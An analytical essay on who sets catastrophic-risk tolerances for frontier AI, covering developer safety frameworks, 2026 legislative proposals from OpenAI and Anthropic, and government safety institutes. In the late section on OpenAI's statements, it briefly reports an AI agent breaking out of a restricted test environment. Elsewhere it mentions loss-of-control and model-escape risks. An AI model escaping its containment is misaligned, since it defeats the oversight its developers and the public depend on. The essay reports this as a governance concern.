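# The argument that AI developers must set catastrophic-risk levels until a competent public body exists

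## What is a risk tolerance, and who sets it for frontier AI today?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their models carry catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control, although laws and company policies define it differently. Developers currently decide for themselves how much of this risk is acceptable before they release a model. One defence of this practice, the interim argument, is that no public body yet has both the expertise and the legal authority to set the acceptable level, so developers must set it until one does. The argument rests on premises about the competence of governments, the reach of the law and the kind of knowledge needed to decide about risk, any of which could be false.

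A risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a decision-maker is prepared to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given harm over a given time. In civil aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. The paper, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, recommends that AI developers express their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can attach a probability to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

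Developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk tolerances. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, at which a developer promises extra safeguards. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is the residual risk. Campos and colleagues describe a fixed relation between tolerance, capability and safeguards, in which any two determine the third. For example, a given tolerance and level of capability determine the minimum strength of safeguards needed to keep the residual risk within the tolerance.

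### From a tolerated probability to a capability threshold

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer worries that a small group without specialist training could use the model to make and release a biological agent.

| Step in the scenario | Assumed value |
|---|---|
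| Groups that make a serious attempt each year | 2 |
| Chance that a group succeeds in producing the agent | *s* |
| Chance that it then releases the agent before the police intervene | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that a release kills at least 1,000 people | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying down the table gives a yearly risk of 2 × *s* × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.01 × *s*. (Strictly, this is an expected number of events, but for rare events the two are almost equal.) If *s* is 0.2% without any AI, the background risk is 1 in 50,000 per year. The model adds to this risk only by raising *s*, so to keep the added risk within 1 in 10,000 per year, *s* can rise by at most one percentage point. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model raises such a group's chance of success from 0.2% to 1.2%.

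The developer still needs a test that detects this level. It could run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in structured rounds. In their computer security example, the experts work out which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then serve as a benchmark tied to that increase in real-world risk.

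If a new model raises *s* to 5.2%, the added risk is 5 in 10,000 per year, which is five times the tolerance. The developer then needs safeguards that prevent at least four-fifths of the added successes. If its filters and account monitoring prevent nine-tenths, the remaining added risk is 1 in 20,000 per year, and the developer can release the model.

The result depends heavily on the risk tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the threshold becomes an increase of ten percentage points, and the same model needs no safeguards. With a tolerance of 1 in 100,000, safeguards that prevent 90% of the added successes are too weak, and the developer would need to prevent 98%. A capability threshold therefore implies a risk tolerance, even if nobody wrote one down. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a direct limit on risk a "risk threshold" and consider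 it a more principled way than a capability threshold to state how much risk is too much.

It is also much harder to apply. Every value in the table is a guess, and two guesses that are each wrong by a factor of three can make the answer wrong by a factor of nine. A real developer would have to add up many scenarios, which is why Campos and colleagues speak of a risk "budget" to divide among the scenarios. They concede that it is still difficult to reliably link test scores to real-world harm with current methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

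### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to train or release a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to adopt one; the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the original version to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December.

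Governments then turned a practice of a few companies into something closer to an industry norm. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK announced jointly with South Korea. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also agreed to explain how they set their thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

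The commitments are voluntary and let companies choose their own thresholds. A company can define these by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, so it could comply without ever naming a tolerated probability. But at the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

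Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, most often for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment. Nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

The thresholds are usually stated in words rather than numbers. G42, a developer based in Abu Dhabi, watches for a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Microsoft sorts models into four levels from low to critical, and justifies its qualitative wording as allowing flexibility while understanding of the risks is still immature. In the terms of the example above, passages like these describe a rise in *s* without giving its size, the other factors, or the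 limit on the product of all the factors.

### What the frameworks contain about acceptable risk

The most detailed check is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from SaferAI. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria come from the framework of Campos and colleagues, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did it for governance. Two others then reviewed everything for consistency.

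Anthropic came top with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. These totals call for some caution because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, the scorers belong to the organisation that devised it, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. The study also rated documents, so a careful company with a thin policy would score badly.

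The findings on risk tolerance are less open to those doubts, because they depend largely on whether the text contains a particular kind of statement. No company stated both a severity of harm and an acceptable probability, though several gave one without the other. xAI specified more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI specified thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but neither company gave an acceptable probability. Meta described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, which earned it the highest score on risk tolerance, 22%. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and expressly declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to its thresholds for misaligned models, which might pursue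 goals their developers did not intend.

A comparison of the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reached a similar result. It found that the first four companies set capability thresholds but gave little explanation of how they chose them. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how to pick a specific threshold. xAI published numerical targets: its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. But the institute found that xAI had tied neither figure to a threat scenario or to particular safeguards. A refusal rate measures only one safeguard, and converting it into a probability of mass death would require estimates of how many people would try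 to misuse the model and how far they would get.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer take this complaint furthest in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group long concerned with extreme risks from AI, but the opinions are their own. They reviewed five frameworks, none later than March 2025, and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to quantify it. A framework could meet their demand without containing the number itself if it pointed to a process for producing calibrated estimates, before and after safeguards and with an allowance for unknown dangers. They also address the objection that critics would attack any figure a company published, and reply that opening the figure to criticism is largely the purpose of publishing it.

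Collman and colleagues also believe that building superintelligence with today's level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, and they expect an honest estimate to show that further scaling is reckless. Developers would dispute that. The finding that numbers are missing doesn't depend on those views, since Stelling and colleagues found the same using a different method and mostly newer documents.

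### Frameworks in 2026

The documents have changed since then, in some ways substantially. Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the new version drops the commitment to pause and recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. That is still a verbal standard. The more relevant addition is a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. These reports could show outsiders roughly how much risk the company had accepted, though only after the decision and mostly by the company's own account. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.4.

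OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control, and that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". This comes closer to a risk tolerance than anything in the 2025 frameworks, but the section on accepting risk gives neither the acceptable probability nor OpenAI's estimates.

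The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, suggests that the other large developers have not closed the gap either. A panel of seven experts graded the safety frameworks of nine companies. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, and the other five got between D and F. The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It found no published framework from the Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

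### Setting the level by implication

A developer that states no risk tolerance still acts on one. If it estimates a model's residual risk at 1 in 20,000 per year and releases it, it has accepted at least that much risk. Releasing a model without an estimate means accepting whatever the risk is. Campos and colleagues conclude that developers across the industry define their tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret.

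As a result, the level can change without anyone announcing it. Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI, where a draft of the company's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had technical reasons for the change. But without a stated tolerance to compare against, an outsider cannot tell whether the company now thought the danger was smaller or was willing to accept more of it.

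Competition can also shift the level. Stelling and colleagues point to clauses in the 2025 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI that allowed each company to weigh its own contribution to risk against what competitors were already doing. If a rival in the worked example has already released an unguarded model that raises *s* to 5.2%, a second model of equal ability adds little further risk, so by this relative measure it may need few safeguards. Yet the two models together leave the public with at least five times the added risk that the developer originally meant to tolerate.

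It is also often unclear who inside a company makes the decision. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations on these risks. It also reports that outsiders cannot tell which of Google DeepMind's internal bodies could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Until regulators do, they think developers should set it, provided that they write the figure down, consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where it is available, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other hazardous industries. Current practice falls short of these conditions. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a score of zero for seeking outside guidance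 about its risk tolerance.

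## What exactly do developers argue?

Campos and colleagues, who are outside researchers, make the interim argument that developers should set the risk tolerance only until regulators do. Developers rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Its parts are spread across company policies, proposals to Congress and essays by chief executives, most of them from June 2026 or later. The companies also disagree about what would end the interim period.

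### The argument and its unstated premises

The argument has three stated premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers are already deciding whether to train and release models that may carry catastrophic risk, and each decision accepts some level of that risk.
2. A body with both the expertise to judge the risk and the legal authority to enforce a limit should set the risk tolerance.
3. No such body exists.
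4. Developers must therefore set the tolerance themselves until one does.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Suppose a construction company has finished a bridge in a town with no qualified inspector. The town could keep the bridge closed until it finds an inspector, or borrow one from the next county, rather than let the company certify its own bridge. The council could also vote on how much risk of collapse the residents will accept, and leave only the measurements to engineers. And if the company had campaigned against paying for an inspector, few people would accept the lack of one as a reason to let the company do the job.

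To exclude the equivalent possibilities for AI, the argument needs four more premises:

5. Development continues in the meantime.
6. Setting an acceptable level of risk takes technical expertise.
7. Developers are the next best choice after the missing public body.
8. Developers are not themselves the reason that no such body exists.

The premise that AI development will continue is partly a forecast about rivals and partly a developer's own decision, because a company that truthfully says it cannot stop the rest of the industry could still stop its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a stop or pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. If a pause is infeasible, everyone has to plan around continued development. But a competent public body might not share his judgement that a pause is undesirable.

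The premise about expertise conflates estimating a risk with deciding whether to accept it. Estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon takes technical expertise, but deciding whether the model's benefits justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of mass death may not. If it doesn't, an ordinary legislature is already qualified to choose the level, and the claim that no suitable body exists is much weaker.

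Developers' one clear qualification as the next best choice is that they have the models and the people who built them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says a frontier evaluation needs access to the model, current methods and the developers' own talent. Khan thinks the US government lacks all three but could acquire them. Even so, developers have to be compared with independent evaluators, state regulators and courts as well as the federal government. The comparison also has to account for the fact that a developer earns money from a release while other people bear most of the danger.

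The last premise differs from the others. Even if it were false, and developers had helped to keep a competent body from forming, somebody would still have to make next month's release decisions, and developers might still be the only people able to make them. But developers could no longer describe the lack of a regulator as a misfortune that had forced the task on them, and outsiders would have reason to doubt that the interim period would ever end.

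### Three strengths of the claim

A developer can use these premises to make claims of very different strength. The weakest is that developers currently decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. The safety frameworks make clear that this is true, but it only describes the present and doesn't justify anything by itself.

A stronger claim is that developers should set the risk levels for now and hand over the decision when a competent public body exists. This is the full interim argument, and it depends on all of the premises above. It also requires terms for the handover, because a company's commitment to hand over the decision has no practical content unless the company identifies who will take over and what event will show that it is time.

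The strongest claim is that developers should keep the final decision even after a competent public body exists. The interim argument cannot support this claim, because it rests on the premise that such a body should set the risk level. Developers would need another reason, such as the concern that governments would abuse a power to block models or that official review would delay useful releases. Both concerns appear in the companies' proposals. A company can also endorse interim authority in its general principles but propose detailed terms that come close to a permanent right to decide, so the terms deserve more attention than the principles.

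### Company policies on who decides now

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company itself determines whether a model's residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI then documents its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group informs the decision, as do external experts "as available and appropriate". US and European authorities have a smaller role, as possible sources of feedback earlier in the process, when OpenAI works out which risks to track. The framework describes OpenAI's current practice but doesn't argue that a company should be the one to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

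Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, takes a view on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. For now, the company decides. Its Risk Reports are to explain whether, in its own view, the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. Anthropic therefore judges what the benefits are worth and estimates the danger itself, although it aims to have credible outside parties review the reports.

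Anthropic doesn't argue that developers should set catastrophic-risk levels in the long run. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, deciding which companies have to argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, auditors and standards organisations might review such arguments through voluntary mechanisms. Where governments regulate, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries don't compete to be lax.

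This is a stopgap claim, but a vague one. "Third parties" could mean private auditors as well as public regulators, so the successor may not be a public body. Anthropic sets no date for the change and no test for whether the third parties are ready. It also does not promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations in the meantime, arguing that less careful competitors might move ahead.

### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

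*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, contains the most emphatic endorsement of public authority in any of these texts. OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must "ultimately" determine the rules and safeguards, and that no single lab, company or special interest should decide the pace of AI innovation.

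OpenAI's proposal relies mainly on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI permanent legal status, funding, the ability to hire quickly at competitive pay, and access to computers cleared for classified work. Once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise" and operational capacity, OpenAI wants the law to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. The evaluation would cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the risk of the system as deployed.

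This looks like a temporary arrangement that would change once CAISI had enough expertise, although OpenAI doesn't specify how much would be enough or who would certify that CAISI had it. Even then, developers would remain responsible for deployment decisions. CAISI could recommend safeguards after its evaluation but couldn't approve or block a release. Developers would have to publish CAISI's findings and how they had responded. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

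Suppose CAISI tested a new model and concluded that, even with its filters on, it would substantially help novices make a biological weapon. CAISI could recommend stronger filters, but the developer could publish the finding alongside its reasons for disagreeing and release the model unchanged. The developer might still face legal consequences, since OpenAI also wants enforceable penalties for breaches of safety obligations and opposes blanket immunity for severe harms. But a court might take years to decide that the filters had been inadequate, and until then the public would be exposed to the level of risk the developer had chosen.

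Khan observes that the less capacity CAISI has, the less the requirement would bind, because an understaffed agency would miss its deadlines. Developers would therefore benefit from CAISI's lack of expertise, which would delay the requirement, and then from its lack of staff, which would let models through once the requirement took effect. Khan also notes that several methods the plan depends on don't yet exist. For example, there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. OpenAI answers that CAISI should develop the measurements with developers and others.

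OpenAI wants the federal law to preempt, or displace, state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that Congress could displace working state laws, such as California's SB 53, years before the federal replacement functions. OpenAI does place preemption after a comprehensive federal framework is "in place". Whether this causes the gap that Khan fears depends on whether "in place" means that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI can do the work.

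OpenAI's terms therefore come close to giving developers a lasting right to decide on individual releases. A milder reading is possible, because OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, and a later Congress could add the power to block releases. But the blueprint includes no stage at which Congress should do so, and OpenAI prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper".

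### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Eight days later Anthropic published its own proposal, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei, its chief executive. Unusually, the essay gives a history of the interim period and declares part of it over. According to Amodei, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, so that legislators could use that evidence to write better-aimed rules when the risks became clearer.

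This case for waiting differs from the one in the numbered premises, because in 2023 nobody had the necessary knowledge, including the developers. Amodei now thinks the wait should end. He points mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier AI posed real risks to computer security. The essay proposes binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing by qualified third parties. Under these rules, the government could block or deter a model that presented unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment".

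The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more tentative about that power. It would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of its risk report.

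Anthropic thus proposes starting with a law rather than waiting for an expert agency. It accepts that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and proposes standards, licences and funding to build one. A government evaluator could later supplement or replace the private ones. Anthropic also sets stricter terms for preemption than OpenAI does. It says Congress should displace state law only if the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the specific functions the federal regime covers.

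Anthropic lays out several options for blocking models without choosing one. An agency could act if a developer had failed to publish the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. Remedies would range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. One possible protection against overreach, which Anthropic calls "Cabined discretion", would prevent the agency from seeking remedies on the basis of its own assessment of the risk.

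That option would determine who sets the tolerance. Under cabined discretion, if a developer rated a model's risk as low and a properly qualified evaluator with full access agreed, the agency could not act, even if its own scientists studied the same evidence and concluded that the model could well cause a mass-casualty attack. If the evaluator instead found a significant risk, the agency could act even if the developer disagreed. The final judgement about risk would therefore pass from the developer to a private evaluator, and the public body would only enforce it.

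The evaluator would also have to decide how large a risk counts as "significant", since Anthropic attaches no probability to the word. In practice, each evaluator would be choosing its own risk tolerance, and these could differ. Anthropic foresees that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. It also presents cabined discretion as only one of several protections that legislators could combine or leave out. Anthropic offers this protection to guard against arbitrary or overly broad regulation, a concern that would apply equally whether or not the agency had expertise.

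### The draft bill of October 2026

By October Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. A judge in Washington would issue the order to halt a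 model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The bill would set a low bar for severity. Its threshold of fifty serious injuries is far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI used to define severe harm in its 2025 framework. For probability, the draft gives no number, only the word "imminent", and if judges read that word in its ordinary sense, it would exclude very large risks. A model that carried a 1 in 100 chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people would exceed the tolerance in the earlier worked example a hundredfold, yet few people would call that event imminent. The developer would still set the tolerance for every risk that did not count as imminent.

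A spokesperson for Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, but the two differ on some important points. In the framework, the ordinary ground for action was a finding of "significant" risk. Anthropic used "imminent" for emergencies, in which an agency might impose a temporary remedy before a court ruled, or a court might hear the case faster. In the October draft, as Politico reported it, no model could be blocked unless the risk was imminent. Automated research, one of the four risks in the framework, was not among the dangers that could justify a block.

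In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. This could happen if the narrow new power displaced broader ones in state law or elsewhere, and the draft would have preempted some state AI laws. Other AI safety advocates also objected. On 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

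### The statements of 30 November 2026

Six weeks later Amodei published five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or start to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would conduct rigorous and mandatory tests.
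- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access roughly like an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The principle on testing would give the government a much broader power to block models than the October draft would. The government could stop a model's training or internal use, as well as its commercial release, if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". The danger would no longer have to be imminent. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. He doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable, but an official would decide, and could presumably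 choose a stricter level than the developer had. Of all the developers' proposals, this one comes closest to letting the government set the risk tolerance. It is still an outline in an essay, and Anthropic could write narrower terms into its revised bill, as it did between June and October.

Amodei also argues against treating developers as adequate substitutes, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Anthropic still makes such decisions for itself. It has delayed the training of its next model from November to January, and now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on improving future ones. No outside body could have required either period to be longer.

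On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that there is reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI developers to agree on shared limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

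Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the common measure. Perplexity scores how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A limit on perplexity would set a capability threshold, but someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept at each score.

Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, because a duty to demonstrate safeguards before each step could stop a company that had none to show. But it is a fair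 criticism of the proposal as it stands, which lets each developer judge its own demonstration.

OpenAI's other statements are mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes another 2026 post in which the company called for an international body that could slow AI development. That body would have much more power than OpenAI's June blueprint offers to CAISI. Altman and Brockman also report that an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and that OpenAI responded in September by suspending work on its strongest models. OpenAI made that decision itself too, at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

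*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) records brief statements made at about the same time by leaders of two other large developers. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was no path forward without regulation. Both men accept a role for government, but neither statement makes clear whether a public body should be able to overrule a company's release decision. VandeHei and Allen quote nobody from Meta, so their account does not show whether Meta regards its own decisions as provisional.

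### The terms compared

The table lists the main texts by date. In each, the developer sets the risk levels now, so the texts differ in the last two columns.

| Date in 2026 | Text | Who decides now | Who decides later | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI, federal blueprint | The developer | Congress sets the rules; the developer still decides on each release, with advice from CAISI | CAISI gains "sufficient" expertise and capacity, which starts mandatory evaluation; nothing triggers a power to block |
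| 10 June | Amodei, essay on policy | The developer | A government able to block models in light of third-party assessment | Congress passes a law |
| 10 June | Anthropic, *Advanced AI Framework* | The developer | An agency or court; under one option, it could act on risk only if the developer or an evaluator had found it | Congress passes a law; independent evaluation starts within six months |
| 8 July | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Anthropic, with some outside review | Third parties, public or private | Not stated |
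| 16 October (leak) | Anthropic's draft bill, as Bot Mutiny summarises it | The developer | A judge for imminent risks above $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries; the developer for all others | Congress passes a law; an evaluator then reports an imminent risk |
| 30 November | Amodei, five principles | The developer | A government able to block training, internal use or release | Congress passes a law |
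| 30 November | OpenAI, post by Altman and Brockman | Each developer | Developers jointly, with "society" deciding how far to go | Developers agree on shared limits; no date or procedure |

The RSP and the November principles both argue that developers should set the levels only temporarily, but only the principles name an event, recognisable to an outsider, that would end this role. The October draft hands over a small part of the decision and leaves the rest with developers indefinitely. OpenAI's blueprint has the same effect, because it requires developers to get the government's advice but not to follow it.

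The two companies also disagree about what public bodies currently lack. OpenAI's blueprint treats expertise as the main shortage and would give CAISI more duties as its skills grow. Anthropic's proposals from June onwards put more weight on legal authority, because licensed private evaluators could supply much of the expertise while the government built up its own. Congress could therefore meet Anthropic's condition by passing a suitable law, even if the agency enforcing it had few specialists. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model against CAISI's advice even if CAISI had all the specialists it needed.

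## Do public bodies have the expertise?

OpenAI's blueprint treats a lack of expertise as the main obstacle to giving a public body more responsibility. But expertise about AI risk covers at least four skills, and a government can have some of them without the others:

- Measuring capability means finding out what a model can do.
- Judging safeguards means working out how much of that ability people can still misuse once filters and monitoring are in place.
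- Estimating the probability of harm also takes knowledge of who might misuse the model and what defences they would face.
- Choosing a tolerance means deciding how much of the resulting risk to accept.

In the earlier biological weapon example, a capability test would give the rise in *s*, the chance that a novice group succeeds. An assessment of safeguards would give the share of the added successes that the safeguards prevent. The other rows of the table, such as the number of groups that try each year, are part of the probability estimate. The limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is the tolerance.

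One reply to the interim argument is that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, are already building the needed expertise. Their published work gives this reply strong support on model capabilities, partial support on safeguards, and little on the probability of catastrophe.

### What the institutes have to work with

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in 2023. By May 2024, its technical team had more than 30 researchers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years.

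The institute's funding is growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will detect biological threats rather than evaluate models. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, the lab could receive twice as much from the two developers as from the Treasury, though the credits probably cost the developers less than that.

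A change of government can disrupt even a well-funded institute. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed UK AISI, and Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could maintain its momentum. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the replacement department to take 12 months to get going, a period he equated with three generations of frontier models.

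CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, appears to be in a weaker position, judging by the resources that OpenAI, in its blueprint, asks Congress to give it. In late 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, worked with UK AISI to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. These joint projects show that the US body can take part in serious capability testing, but they don't show how much it could do alone.

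The European AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models for the European Commission, gets technical assistance from METR, a nonprofit. METR also partners with UK AISI and belongs to a consortium set up by its US counterpart, and developers let it use the models it studies for free. Governments and companies therefore rely partly on the same small group of specialists. That group can raise large sums. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured funding commitments of around $71 million in six months.

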